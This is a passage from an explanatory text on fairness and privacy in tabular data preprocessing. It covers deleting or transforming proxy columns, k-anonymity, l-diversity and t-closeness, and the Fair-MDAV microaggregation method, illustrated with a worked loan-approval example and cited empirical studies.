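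Ceccon and colleagues also measured how much harm proxies do when the labels are biased. They changed the labels of some high-income women in the training data to "low income", trained models without the protected attribute, and tested them on unaltered records. In Adult, the gap in true positive rates between men and women rose from 8 points to 21 when they changed a fifth of those labels, and to 55 when they changed all of them. In Folktables, where the proxies are weak, changing every such label for the disadvantaged group raised the gap only from 5 points to 9. So a model trained without the protected attribute can still learn almost all of the bias in its labels if the other columns reveal who belongs to the group.

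### Columns that correlate with it

Ceccon and colleagues then deleted the column that revealed the most about the group, retrained the model, and repeated this until the remaining columns no longer revealed the group. Each deletion reduced the damage from the biased labels, and the improvement was larger in Adult than in Folktables. This is good evidence for deleting proxies when the labels are unjust.

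The information lost by deleting a column depends on why that column predicts the label. According to Sharma, the US Federal Reserve's definition of a proxy covers only features that predict the outcome solely through their association with a group. Postcode in the loan table meets that definition because, among applicants of the same sex, approval does not depend on it, so deleting it loses only information about sex.

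Most correlated columns are different. Suppose the bank also records whether applicants have a steady income, that 360 of the 600 men and 120 of the 400 women do, and that income is unrelated to postcode within each sex. The officers approved five in six of the men and five in six of the women with a steady income, and nobody else. This gives the same totals as before, 300 men and 100 women. A model that uses income can approve everyone with a steady income. Its decisions match the officers' on 920 of the 1,000 records, and its approval rate is 30 percentage points higher for men than for women.

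If a curator deletes income because it correlates with sex but overlooks postcode, the model goes back to approving everyone in X. Its decisions match the officers' on only 560 records, and the gap is 60 points. A woman in Y with a steady income scores 0.32, while a man in X without one scores 0.46. Deleting both columns closes the gap, but then every applicant scores 0.40 and the bank cannot tell them apart. Either way, people with good records lose most, and they lose more if they belong to the group that does worse on average, because the remaining columns lower their scores.

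Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, measured how much a model's predictions worsen when a proxy is deleted. The model uses Californian census records to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Low education is a proxy for the census category "some other race alone", whose members make up 12% of the whole data set but 29% of people without a high-school diploma. Deleting education lowered the model's AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. The loss is small partly because the other columns carry much of the same information, and it would grow if the curator deleted more columns.

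The curator therefore needs a rule for which columns to delete. Correlation, like total variation distance, can miss rare but revealing values. In a simulation by Sharma, a value that only 1% of people had identified a group with 92% certainty, yet its correlation with the group was just 0.19. Sharma's test takes the most revealing value in a column and divides its frequency among members of the group by its frequency among everyone else. For postcode X, with men as the group, this ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Sharma uses limits of 3 and 19 as illustrations, and the bank would flag postcode under the first and keep it under the second. The choice of limit is a matter of policy. Lenders, for instance, widely accept credit scores even though scores differ between demographic groups.

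### Transforming columns instead of deleting them

A curator can try to keep a column's useful information while hiding what it reveals about the group, as the repair method of Feldman and colleagues and the adversarial training of Madras and colleagues do. An older technique, learned fair representations, replaces each record with a mixture of typical profiles, or prototypes. *Fair mapping* (Gambs, 2022) explains that each prototype is equally likely to represent a member of either group, so knowing someone's prototypes does not reveal their group. The prototypes must still predict the label and retain enough detail to reconstruct the original record approximately.

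Moving both groups towards some middle distribution can produce unrealistic data. Gambs warns that a person who only finished high school may end up with a doctorate. Gambs's own method leaves the privileged group unchanged and moves everyone else onto that group's distribution with as little change as possible. The target distribution at least exists in reality, and a bank can keep using a model it trained on the original data.

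In the table with incomes, the share of women with a steady income would have to rise from 30% to 60%, so 120 women without a steady income would be recorded as having one. The column would then reveal nothing about sex, and a model that approved everyone with a steady income would approve 60% of both men and women. Unlike deletion, this still lets the bank prefer some women to others. But if income determines who can repay, the 120 women receive loans that they cannot afford. Some people would accept that harm if the income gap is itself a product of discrimination, but the mapping cannot show whether income determines repayment or whether discrimination caused the gap.

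*Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to limit how much preprocessing distorts individual records. The method uses a random rule to change features and labels, subject to two constraints. Approval rates must be nearly the same for all groups, and no individual's record may change too much on average, so that, for example, a very low credit score does not become a very high one. Among the rules that meet both constraints, the method chooses the one that keeps the whole table closest to the original. Without the limit on individual changes, the best rule would be to replace every record with a random draw from the table, which would equalize approval rates and preserve the overall distribution but ignore everything about the actual applicant.

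Sharma's version changes only the problem column. A small model uses each person's other columns to compute a correction, which it adds to their value in the problem column. Training lowers the highest concentration of group members at any level of that column, with a penalty for large corrections. In the Californian data, one setting reduced that highest concentration from 29% to 16% and kept about three quarters of the accuracy that education contributed. Random noise strong enough to reduce it to 20% eliminated that contribution.

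To build any of these transformations, the curator needs the attribute to be hidden. Khodadadian and colleagues show that access to this attribute can considerably improve the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. Gambs's and Sharma's methods need it only during training, so new applicants do not have to disclose it. People remain as easy to re-identify as before if their birth date and postcode stay unchanged.

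### When unawareness helps and when it hurts

Deleting protected attributes has a legal advantage over transforming data. US law prohibits lenders from basing decisions on these attributes, and a bank can quickly show that its model doesn't take them as inputs. The legal position on proxies is less clear. Sharma cites interviews in which practitioners complained that regulators give them no concrete metrics, and does not claim that an adjusted column complies with all anti-discrimination law.

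Deletion also reduces the harm from a data breach, because a thief cannot read a value that the bank has not kept. This matters more for ethnicity, religion or HIV status, which may be secret, than for sex, which rarely is. Proxies weaken this protection because the thief can use them to guess the deleted value, but some guesses will be wrong.

Leaving out the attribute can reduce bias as well. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (Licoppe, An and colleagues, 2026) compares two models trained on emergency visits to a Boston hospital, one with race and one without. Adding race left accuracy at 76.8%, but it lowered the predicted probability of admission by an average of 3.1 percentage points for Black patients and 5 for Hispanic patients, and raised it by 1.9 for White patients. When the researchers shuffled the race labels in a version of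 the data with equally large groups, these shifts nearly vanished. The models were trained to predict past decisions by hospital staff. If staff admitted some groups too rarely, a model given race learns to repeat that pattern.

The argument against deleting a protected attribute is that the model then cannot correct for real differences between groups. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of male and female applicants with identical finances, and 90% of the women and 80% of the men would repay. A model without data on sex estimates an 85% chance of repayment for all of them. It overestimates the women's risk of default by half (15% instead of 10%), and the men pay less for their loans than their risk would justify.

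Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, found this pattern in about 80,000 personal loans from a US online lending platform whose model excludes race and gender. If the platform priced risk correctly, loans to each group should be about equally profitable. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, against 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers got relatively favourable terms. The platform aimed for higher returns from men and Black borrowers than from most other groups, so its pricing targets do not explain the difference. The platform only had estimates of race and gender, starting from applicants' names. It also withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a similar model on the same features. Their model underestimated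 the risk of Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of women. Adding race and gender would correct both errors, but it would violate fair lending law and make loans more expensive for Black borrowers.

Other lending studies also found that removing gender can disadvantage women. In an experiment on records from the lender Home Credit, *Improving Fairness in Credit Lending Models using Subgroup Threshold Optimization* (2024) found that models without gender denied loans to creditworthy women 1–6% more often. Ovchinnikov (2022), in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*, describes a simulation of three legal regimes, in which lenders may use gender, may collect it but not use it in individual decisions, or may do neither. Banning its use substantially increased discrimination and slightly reduced profit. The full study, *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence,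 and Gender Bias*, traces the effect in machine-learning models to the training procedure, which built and selected different features when gender was removed. Restoring that information by guessing each applicant's gender and giving the model the guess reduced discrimination.

In medicine, errors from removing protected attributes can be fatal. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* compares two versions of a model that guides screening decisions, one with race and ethnicity and one without. The version without them predicted only 61% of the number of advanced cancers that occurred among Black women. It placed 47.5% of the Black women who had advanced breast cancer in the intermediate or high risk group, compared with 75.3% for the full model. It also overestimated the risk for Asian women by 28%.

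The hospital and breast cancer studies reach opposite conclusions largely because their labels differ. Admission to hospital is a decision that may be biased, whereas advanced cancer is a fact about the patient. When the label records a decision that the curator distrusts, hiding group membership from the model can keep out some of the prejudice. When it records an outcome, hiding group membership more often adds errors, and which group they harm depends on the data. With either kind of label, deleting the attribute everywhere also prevents anyone from measuring the gap between groups, so a curator may prefer to keep it for training and audits and withhold it only from decisions.

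Sometimes a curator can replace a protected attribute with the factors it stood in for. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes a 2007 calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after a previous caesarean. It gave Black and Hispanic women a 15–18% lower chance than White women. The 2021 version uses clinical factors such as chronic high blood pressure instead of race and performs equally well. A heart-risk model that the American Heart Association developed from more than six million health records replaced race with biomarkers, medication history and measures of social deprivation, and its performance is comparable to its predecessor's. However, replacing race this way means collecting more detailed and often more confidential data about each patient.

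## Generalising and suppressing records

Generalisation is milder than deleting a column, because it replaces exact values with broader ones, such as a date of birth with a decade. Suppression deletes single values or whole records that still stand out after that. Curators usually combine the two to make a table k-anonymous. Both also change what a model can learn about men and women, and whether the model becomes fairer depends largely on which columns lose detail.

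### Making a table k-anonymous

Suppose the bank adds each applicant's date of birth to the loan table and wants to release it. The quasi-identifiers are now sex, postcode and date of birth, and the loan decision is the confidential attribute. The bank chooses k, the minimum size of a set of look-alike records, and lists coarser versions of each quasi-identifier. A date can become a year, a decade or "any date", and a postcode can lose its last digits. The bank then coarsens the columns until nearly every set of look-alike records has at least k members, and deletes the records in the sets that are still too small.

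If birth dates are spread evenly over forty years and the bank replaces them with birth years, each of the 80 women in postcode X has a chance of $(39/40)^{79}$, or 13.5%, of being the only one born in her year. About 11 of them are still unique, as are about 6 of the 120 men in Y and practically nobody in the two larger groups. Deleting these 17 records makes the table 2-anonymous, but it removes 14% of the women in X, compared with 1.7% of all rows. If the bank uses decades instead, the 80 women fall into four sets of about 20, and the bank can keep every record.

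Coarsening can apply to a whole column or only to some records. Slijepčević, Henzl and colleagues (2021), in *k-Anonymity in Practice*, use the example of postcode 3500, which becomes 350*. Under full-domain generalisation, every record with 3500 changes. Under local generalisation, some records keep the exact code, so the table loses less detail. Mondrian, a widely used algorithm, starts with everyone in a single set and cuts the set in two at the median of the column with the widest range. It repeats this until any further cut would leave fewer than k people on one side. (Microaggregation, which replaces values with averages, is another way to make records alike.)

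### What look-alike records still reveal

k-anonymity hides which record belongs to whom, but an outsider may not need to know that. If the bank stopped at sets of five, about a quarter of the sets of five women would contain only refusals, since $0.75^5$ is 24%. Anyone who knew that a woman of that description had applied would then know that the bank had turned her down. For sets of five men the figure is 3%. The same k therefore protects refused women much less than refused men. Domingo-Ferrer and Soria-Comas (2015), in *From t-Closeness to Differential Privacy and Vice Versa in Data Anonymization*, describe basic k-anonymity as protection against identity disclosure only.

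l-diversity adds the requirement that each set contain at least l different values of the confidential attribute. In a toy hospital table in *(ℓ,δ)-Diversity* (2025), two women share a postcode, and one has osteoporosis and the other cervical cancer. An outsider who knows that a neighbour is one of the two cannot tell which illness she has. That protection can disappear if a second hospital releases a table in which the same neighbour shares a set with an asthma patient and the set's other illness is osteoporosis. The condition is also weak for a yes/no attribute such as the loan decision. A set with 19 refusals and one approval has two different values, but an outsider can still be 95% sure that any given member was refused.

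t-closeness addresses this by limiting how far each set may differ from the whole table. Pratesi, in *t-closeness*, gives an example in which four of seven patients are women, and three of the four had a stroke, compared with four of all seven patients. The women's set is 2-diverse, but it still tells an outsider that a woman in it has a 75% chance of having had a stroke, against 57% for a patient picked at random.

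For a yes/no attribute, the distance is the difference between the share in a set and the share in the whole table. In the original loan table, the approval rate in the sets of men is 0.10 above the overall rate, and the rate in the sets of women is 0.15 below it. The table is therefore 0.15-close, as well as 80-anonymous.

Researchers introduced these privacy models partly to spare curators the work of testing how much a release reveals. Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez (2025), in *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models*, examined the main ones and found that they may not protect people adequately because of problems in their definitions. Curators therefore still have reason to try the attacks on a release that meets a chosen value of k.

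### Applying t-closeness to the protected attribute

The same condition can limit bias if the curator applies it to sex instead of the loan decision. Sex is then no longer a feature, and every set of records with the same coarsened features must have nearly the same share of women as the whole table.

Let $p$ be the share of women in the table. Suppose the set $E$ contains a share $w_E$ of all records, and a share $p_E$ of the people in it are women. The share of all women who are in $E$ is $w_E p_E/p$, and the share of all men who are in it is $w_E(1-p_E)/(1-p)$. The difference is

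$$\frac{w_E\,p_E}{p}-\frac{w_E(1-p_E)}{1-p}=\frac{w_E\,(p_E-p)}{p(1-p)}.$$

The total variation distance $d$ is half the sum of the absolute differences. If every $p_E$ is within $t$ of $p$, then, because the $w_E$ add up to 1,

$$d=\frac{1}{2p(1-p)}\sum_E w_E\,|p_E-p|\;\le\;\frac{t}{2p(1-p)}.$$

A model that sees only the coarsened features must treat everyone in a set alike, so its statistical parity gap is at most $d$. With 40% women and $t=0.05$, the gap cannot exceed about 10 points, whatever model and cut-off the bank uses. In the loan table, $t$ is much higher, at 0.33, because postcode X is 14% women and Y is 73%. The formula then allows a gap of 68 points, though the exact distance is 0.6. With only two postcodes, the bank would have to merge them to bring $t$ down to 0.05. In a city with twenty, it could combine mostly male and mostly female areas with similar incomes and keep the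 column useful.

The condition also limits the ratio of approval rates. If a set is at least 35% women, the share of all women in it is at least 0.81 times the share of all men in it. The same holds for any combination of sets, so a model that makes the same decision for everyone in a set must approve women at no less than 81% of the men's rate. This narrowly satisfies the 80% rule of thumb, even if the bank approves only 1% of applicants, where the guessing test of Feldman and colleagues is almost uninformative.

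The limit on the gap is looser when one group is small. If women were 5% of the table, $t=0.05$ would allow a gap of 53 points, and the curator would need a $t$ below 0.01 to bring the limit back to 10. Small sets are also a problem. With $t=0.05$, a set of ten people must contain exactly four women, which an algorithm can often arrange. But ten records are too few to predict the share of women among the next hundred applicants with the same features, because the standard error of the estimate is 15 percentage points. The guarantee therefore holds exactly for the table but only approximately for new people. It also fails if the model uses any exact column that the curator did not use to form the sets.

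### The choice of column

k-anonymity alone gives no such limit, because it counts look-alike records without regard to who they are. Take again the version of the loan table with a column for steady income, in which the officers approved only people who had one. The smallest set is the 24 women in X with a steady income. If the bank wants k to be 25, it can hide any one of the three columns. The table shows what happens when a model then approves everyone whose set had a past approval rate of at least 0.4.

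| Hidden column | Smallest set | Parity gap | Gap in true positive rates | Decisions matching the officers' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode | 120 | 30 points | 0 points | 920 of 1,000 |
| Sex | 168 | 30 points | 0 points | 920 of 1,000 |
| Steady income | 80 | 100 points | 100 points | 600 of 1,000 |

All three tables are 25-anonymous. In the last one, the column that separated good applicants from bad ones is no longer available to the model but sex still is, so the model approves every man and no woman.

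### Early work on anonymisation and discrimination

Hajian's thesis, *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013), works out such cases systematically. It measures bias by α-protection, which concerns rules of the form "applicants from this group, in these circumstances, are refused". One version divides the group's refusal rate by that of everyone else in the same circumstances. A table is α-protective if this ratio is below α for every rule that covers enough records. In the original loan table, the officers refused 75% of the women and 50% of the men, so the ratio is 1.5 and the table fails at α = 1.2, the value Hajian uses in most examples. The circumstances can include any other column, so the test also covers subgroups, such as women with a medium salary.

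Hajian chose generalisation partly for legal reasons. Other methods of removing bias change people's labels or protected attributes. According to the thesis, some countries, such as Sweden, do not accept data altered in this way but do allow generalisation.

One example in the thesis has seven credit applicants. The lender refused two of the three women and one of the four men, a ratio of 2.7. Replacing one person's sex with "any sex" changes the ratio, and the direction depends on whose record it is:

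- If the person is a refused woman or an approved man, the ratio falls to 2.
- If she is an approved woman, it rises to 4.
- If he is a refused man, no refused men remain in the comparison and the ratio has no upper limit.

Deleting the whole record has the same effect on this ratio. An algorithm that picks records only because they are rare may therefore reduce or increase the bias.

Coarsening a whole column can also either reduce bias or spread it. If a table is biased against dancers, grouping ages into bands does not help them, and merging dancers and writers into "artists" may pass the bias on to the merged category. Merging can also reveal bias. Refusals of 30-year-old men and of 31-year-old men may each be too few to count as a pattern, but a band from 30 to 34 may contain enough. Hajian concludes that full-domain generalisation reduces discrimination more than local generalisation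 or suppression, because it can replace every instance of "female" and "male" at once.

However, replacing every "female" and "male" amounts to deleting the column for sex, which leaves proxies such as postcode in place. Hajian proposes extending the test to columns that correlate with the protected attribute. For example, a curator could merge a mostly Black postcode with neighbouring ones.

The thesis also gives an algorithm that finds every full-domain generalisation that is both k-anonymous and α-protective. It extends Incognito, which tests generalisations from finest to coarsest and skips the coarser versions of any table that is k-anonymous, because they must be k-anonymous too. α-protection has a similar property, but only for the protected columns and for some versions of the ratio. When two groups merge, their joint refusal rate lies between the two separate rates, so the merged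 group cannot be treated worse than the worse-treated of the two. Merging circumstances, such as age groups, can create a new gap. Men and women may have equal approval rates within each of two age groups, but the merged group may still show a gap if a larger share of the men than of the women is in the age group with the higher approval rate.

In *Generalization-based privacy preservation and discrimination prevention in data publishing and mining*, Hajian, Domingo-Ferrer and Farràs (2014) present an algorithm for generalising tables so that they are both k-anonymous and α-protective. In their ten-person example, three coarsenings of sex and race give 3-anonymity, but only the two that hide sex are also 1.2-protective for sex. They then ran the algorithm on the Adult dataset, with eight columns as quasi-identifiers. The tables that met both conditions were about as detailed as those that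 were only k-anonymous, and decision trees trained on them were equally accurate or slightly less so. The extra loss appeared mainly when k was large, α was small and several attributes were protected. The experiments measured running time, detail and accuracy, but not how fairly the trained models treat people. The evidence for fairness is limited to the α-protection of the tables.

Ruggieri (2013), in *Data Anonymity Meets Non-Discrimination*, proved that a t-close table is also α-protective, for an α that depends on t and on the measure of discrimination. He used this result to adapt Mondrian. Ruggieri (2014), in *Using t-closeness anonymity to control for non-discrimination*, extended the approach to Sabre, an algorithm that sorts records into buckets and redistributes them into sets.

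For example, suppose sex is a quasi-identifier, the loan decision is the confidential attribute and $t$ is 0.05. The overall refusal rate is 60%, so the refusal rate in every set lies between 55% and 65%. No group's rate can then be more than 65/55, or about 1.18, times another's, so the table is 1.2-protective.

This limits the bias in the records, but the bias in a model's decisions can be much larger. If the bank hides sex in the original loan table and keeps postcode, the approval rates in X and Y are both within 0.1 of the overall rate, so the table is 0.1-close for the loan decision. But a model with a cut-off of 0.4 produces the 60-point gap between men and women. Only closeness for the protected attribute limits the gap a model can produce from the features.

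### An audit of trained models

Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups?*, measured what trained models do after anonymisation. They used three data sets:

- a reconstructed version of Adult, with 45,849 people
- COMPAS, with 5,278 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and the risk scores they received
- a 10% sample of the 1.6 million people in ACSIncome, which comes from a 2018 US census survey.

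The label was whether a person's income or risk score was above the median. Arcolezi and colleagues measured the gaps between men and women and between racial groups.

They assumed the worst case for privacy and treated every attribute except the label as a quasi-identifier, including gender and race. They varied k from 2 to 100, set l to 2 and t to 0.45, 0.50 or 0.55, and allowed the software to delete up to 20% of the records because it had failed to reach the higher values of k with limits of 15% or less. They coarsened the test records in the same way as the training records. The main model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and they averaged the results over 40 runs.

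On Adult, with gender as the protected attribute, the equalised odds difference rose from 0.2 without anonymisation to nearly 0.8 at k = 100, and the parity gap rose from 0.38 to about 0.68. The increases were similar for k-anonymity and t-closeness. The equalised odds difference rose about fourfold and could have risen at most fivefold, because it cannot exceed 1. These results do not match the paper's abstract, which describes the worst deterioration as "up to four orders of magnitude".

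Their formula for the equalised odds difference compares true positive rates but not false positive rates, so it measures what other authors call equal opportunity. A difference of nearly 0.8 is still very large, because it means the model recognised at most slightly more than 20% of the high earners in the group it served worse.

The damage was smaller elsewhere. For race in Adult, the gaps rose slightly, and only for some values of k. In COMPAS and ACSIncome, at least two of the three group measures (the third is the difference in accuracy) got consistently worse for both gender and race. The results were similar when Arcolezi and colleagues trained on as little as 10% of the data, or replaced XGBoost with a neural network or one of two other tree-based methods.

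The gaps also depended on the income threshold used to define the label. They were largest for splits near the middle and smaller below the 30th or above the 70th percentile. The headline figures use the median split, so they fall in the range where the gaps are largest.

Individual fairness seemed to improve. One measure compares each person's prediction with those of the 100 most similar people, and the average difference was almost zero from k = 10 upwards. The paper reports that a second measure, of consistency among neighbours, also improved, but its formula counts matching predictions while its text treats lower values as better, so the first measure is more reliable evidence. A third measure, based on the Lipschitz condition, gave mixed results.

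Arcolezi and colleagues warn against reading much into these improvements, and the loan table illustrates why. If the bank hides steady income, a woman with a steady income and a woman without one have identical records, so any model gives them the same answer. The measure counts this as fair treatment of similar people, even though only one of the women has a steady income.

### Why the audit and the early work disagree

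The limit of $t/(2p(1-p))$ did not apply to the audit, because the limit requires every set to have nearly the same share of women and the features to exclude sex. In the audit, t-closeness applied to the label and gender was a quasi-identifier, so a set could consist entirely of men or entirely of women.

The values of t were also too loose to have much effect. When the label splits the data at the median, about half of all records are positive, so even a set in which everyone has the same label is only about 0.5 away from the overall share. Limits of 0.50 and 0.55 therefore exclude almost no sets, while 0.45 excludes only those with fewer than 5% or more than 95% positive labels. Arcolezi and colleagues recommend k = 10 and t = 0.5 as a moderate setting, but with a median split, that t protects the label little more than k-anonymity alone does.

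Hajian also treated the protected attributes as quasi-identifiers, so that choice cannot explain the whole disagreement. The difference is that Hajian's algorithm checks each k-anonymous table for bias and rejects those that fail, whereas the software in the audit stopped once the table was anonymous. It could keep gender and blur education or occupation, much as the bank could hide steady income. Arcolezi and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to the way coarsening and deletion distort the relationships between the protected attribute, the other features and the label. Their results are good evidence that anonymising without regard to the protected attribute can make a model much less fair. The audit did not test coarsening that holds each set to the overall share of the protected group, so the results do not count against that method.

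### Deleting the people who stand out

Suppression can remove a whole minority while hardly changing the size of the table. Suppose a table of 1,000 people lists each person's ethnicity and one of eight occupations. The 960 members of the majority fall into eight sets of 120, and the 40 members of the minority into eight sets of 5. The simplest way to reach k = 10 is to delete the small sets. This removes every member of the minority but only 4% of the records.

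A model trained on the remaining records applies the majority's patterns to minority applicants. If it misclassifies half of them, the overall error rate rises by at most 2 percentage points, so a curator who checks only overall accuracy may not notice. The curator could instead merge the occupations in pairs, which gives minority sets of 10 without deleting any records. With local generalisation, only the minority's records need to lose this detail.

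The suppression allowance often determines which of the two solutions is used. Arcolezi and colleagues allowed 20%, which would permit the deletion. Slijepčević and colleagues allowed 3% in their main experiments, which would rule it out and force the algorithm to coarsen the occupations.

Deletion can also harm privacy. In the table with steady incomes, the bank could reach k = 25 by deleting the 24 women in X who have a steady income, which is 2.4% of the records. Those 24 include all 20 women in X whom the officers approved, so the 56 who remain were all refused. Anyone who knows that a woman from X is still in the table therefore knows that she was refused. Before the deletion, the chance that she had been refused was 75%. The remaining table satisfies k-anonymity but not l-diversity.

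Arcolezi and colleagues tested suppression allowances from 10% to 50% at k = 10 and found no consistent effect on the gaps between groups. A moderate allowance slightly reduced the racial gaps in Adult, perhaps because the deleted outliers had distorted them, while in ACSIncome the gaps stayed the same or grew. Similar people received less consistent predictions as the allowance rose. Accuracy mostly held steady or improved slightly, which fits the example, since deleting rare records tends to leave a table that is easier to predict. The audit provides little evidence about very small groups. In COMPAS, for instance, Arcolezi and colleagues removed all defendants who were not Black or White before anonymising the data.

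### What coarsening costs in accuracy

Slijepčević and colleagues compared four k-anonymity algorithms on four data sets, using four kinds of classifier and every k from 2 to 100. They scored the models by F1, which penalises both missed positives and false alarms. Scores generally fell as k rose, but how much they fell depended on the data and the algorithm.

On the Adult dataset, which covers 45,222 people, three of the four algorithms reduced classification performance very little, even at k = 100. On a dataset of 830 mammography records, Mondrian did well up to k = 59, but performance then fell by between 18% and 58%, depending on the classifier. At k = 59, each group must contain at least 7% of the records, so Mondrian can make few cuts. Mondrian was still the best of the four algorithms overall.

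Optimal Lattice Anonymization, which uses full-domain generalisation, was the least stable algorithm. On Adult, its results jumped up and down as k changed, and at k = 85 XGBoost did no better than always predicting the most common label. At that value of k, the algorithm had completely generalised marital status, and being married was the value most strongly correlated with high income.

Hajian concludes that full-domain generalisation is the most effective kind against discrimination. It works by hiding a value in every record, which can also remove a useful column altogether. Marital status may be an example of both effects. Hajian lists it among the attributes that US law protects, so an α-protective algorithm might select the same coarsening that ruined the accuracy.

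Curators can recover some accuracy by choosing which columns to generalise or suppress. Stinar, Xiong and Bosch, in *An Approach to Improve k-Anonymization Practices in Educational Data Mining*, focus anonymisation on the columns that matter least for the prediction. On five student datasets of 115 to 649 students or records each, this made models 30.59% more accurate on average than models trained on data anonymised the usual way.

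Such guidance can also make the models fairer, depending on which column best predicts the label. In the loan table with steady incomes, income predicts the officers' decisions best, so guided anonymisation would keep it and hide sex or postcode, which avoids the 100-point gap. In the original table, which has no income column, sex is the best predictor, so the same guidance would keep this protected attribute and blur the postcode. A model with a cut-off of 0.4 would then again approve every man and no woman.

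## Averaging records and correcting labels together

Microaggregation is an alternative to generalisation in which a curator sorts the records into sets of at least k similar people and replaces each person's values with the set's average. Four applicants aged 31, 33, 34 and 38 would all be recorded as 34 instead of "30 to 39". Soria-Comas, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues point out in *t-Closeness through Microaggregation* (2015) that this keeps numbers as numbers, preserves more detail than generalisation and reduces the influence of outliers. Averages work badly for some columns, such as postcode. If six applicants live in postcode X and four in Y, all ten would be recorded as "60% in X", which isn't true of any of them.

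How much accuracy averaging loses also depends on the task. *Forecasting Anonymized Electricity Load Profiles* (2025) reports that microaggregation barely affected forecasts of aggregate electricity use. A bank decides on one applicant at a time, so it needs some of the differences between applicants that averaging removes.

### How Fair-MDAV works

González-Zelaya, Salas and colleagues (2024) combine averaging records with correcting labels in *Fair and Private Data Preprocessing through Microaggregation*. Their method, Fair-MDAV, builds on MDAV, a standard microaggregation algorithm.

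The curator chooses a set size, and every set must have the same proportions of the two groups as the whole table. In the loan table, a set of ten has four women and six men. The algorithm computes the average of all records and finds the applicant farthest from it. It groups this applicant with the nearest applicants of each sex until the set is full, removes the set from the table, and repeats this with the remaining records. It then replaces each feature with its average over the set but leaves sex and the loan decision (the label) unchanged. Finally, it changes labels within each set until the women's approval rate is at least τ (tau) times the men's. With τ = 0 it changes no labels.

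Take a set in which the officers approved one of the four women and three of the six men, the same rates as in the whole loan table. With τ = 1, the curator can correct the set in either direction:

| | Women approved | Men approved | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 0 |
| Upward correction | 2 of 4 (50%) | 3 of 6 (50%) | 1 |
| Downward correction | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 6 (17%) | 2 |

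Downward correction needs two changes because the men's rate is still 33% after the first. The second takes it below the women's rate.

Upward correction can overshoot too. If the officers approved two of the six men in a set, two of the four women must be approved, because approving one would give a rate of only 25%, against the men's 33%. Sets in which the women already do better keep their labels. In the loan table, approvals are unrelated to postcode within each sex, so they fall more or less at random across the sets. With τ = 1, the women's overall rate would rise to about 60%, ten points above the men's. With τ = 0.7, the women's rate would be about 47%. González-Zelaya and colleagues saw a similar effect when they corrected labels without averaging. On all three data sets, the parity gap was smallest for τ between 0.5 and 0.7, and higher values put the formerly disadvantaged group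 ahead. With averaging, τ = 1 worked best.

### Which labels to change

Kamiran and Calders introduced this kind of relabelling in 2012 and called it "massaging". A model ranks the applicants. The curator then relabels the highest-ranked refused women as approved and the same number of the lowest-ranked approved men as refused, so the total number of approvals stays the same. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) describes a related rule in the ThemisML library, which relabels records based on their distance from the decision boundary.

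Ranking can backfire when the model relies on a proxy. Equalising the loan table takes 60 changes for each sex, which leaves both with a 40% approval rate. If the model ranks by postcode alone, these changes approve every refused woman in X and refuse every approved man in Y. The approval rate rises from 46% to 57% in X and falls from 32% to 18% in Y. The labels now satisfy parity, but a model trained on postcode is more likely than before to approve everyone in X and nobody in Y, which would produce a 60-point gap between the sexes.

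Fair-MDAV avoids this problem because it corrects each set separately and needs no ranking. After averaging, the women in a set have identical features, so which of them gets the new label doesn't affect the model.

Unlike the previous two methods, *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) is designed to identify which labels are wrong. It weighs a model's confidence in each label, the labels of similar records, and how much changing the label would improve parity. Sulaiman and Roy report a better balance of accuracy and parity than an earlier correction method, especially when many labels are wrong. GFLC offers no privacy protection.

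### New applicants

Every Fair-MDAV set has the same mix of men and women, so the averaged features have the same distribution for both sexes, with a total variation distance of zero. A model applied to averaged features would therefore have no parity gap. But new applicants have exact values, so a gap is still possible.

Suppose that income is the only feature in the version of the loan table where 360 men and 120 women have a steady income and the officers approved only people who have one. Fair-MDAV first forms 30 sets in which everyone has a steady income. This uses up all the women who have one, so each of the next 30 sets combines six men with a steady income and four women without. The last 40 sets contain only people without a steady income. After averaging, the income column contains the values 1, 0.6 and 0, and 40% of the people with each value are women.

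A model that approves everyone with a value of at least 0.6 approves 60% of both sexes in this table. Among new applicants, whose values are all either 1 or 0, the same model approves 60% of the men and 30% of the women. Relabelling does not close this gap for a model that can treat the three values separately, because most of the changed labels belong to women in the mixed sets, and no new applicant has the value 0.6.

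Fair-MDAV therefore gives no guarantee about new decisions, and its fairness has to be measured.

### Results on three data sets

González-Zelaya and colleagues used the datasets Adult (48,842 people, with sex as the protected attribute), COMPAS (6,907 defendants, race) and German Credit (1,000 borrowers, sex). They varied the set size from 10 to 100 and τ from 0 to 1, and trained four kinds of classifier. They changed only the training records and measured accuracy and fairness on separate, unaltered records.

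The table shows results for logistic regression on Adult. The uncorrected baseline comes from González Zelaya's (2022) thesis, *Fairness-Aware Data Preprocessing for Classification Tasks*, which also covers Fair-MDAV. PFLR* is a logistic regression designed to be both fair and differentially private. A smaller epsilon means stricter privacy.

| Method | Privacy setting | Parity gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
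| No correction | none | 0.18 | 85% |
| Fair-MDAV | t = 0.05, k = 10 | 0.02 | 79% |
| Fair-MDAV | t = 0.19, k = 20 | 0.04 | 79% |
| Fair-MDAV | k = 100 | 0.05 | 78% |
| PFLR* | epsilon = 10 | 0.02 | 76% |
| PFLR* | epsilon = 0.1 | 0.00 | 75% |

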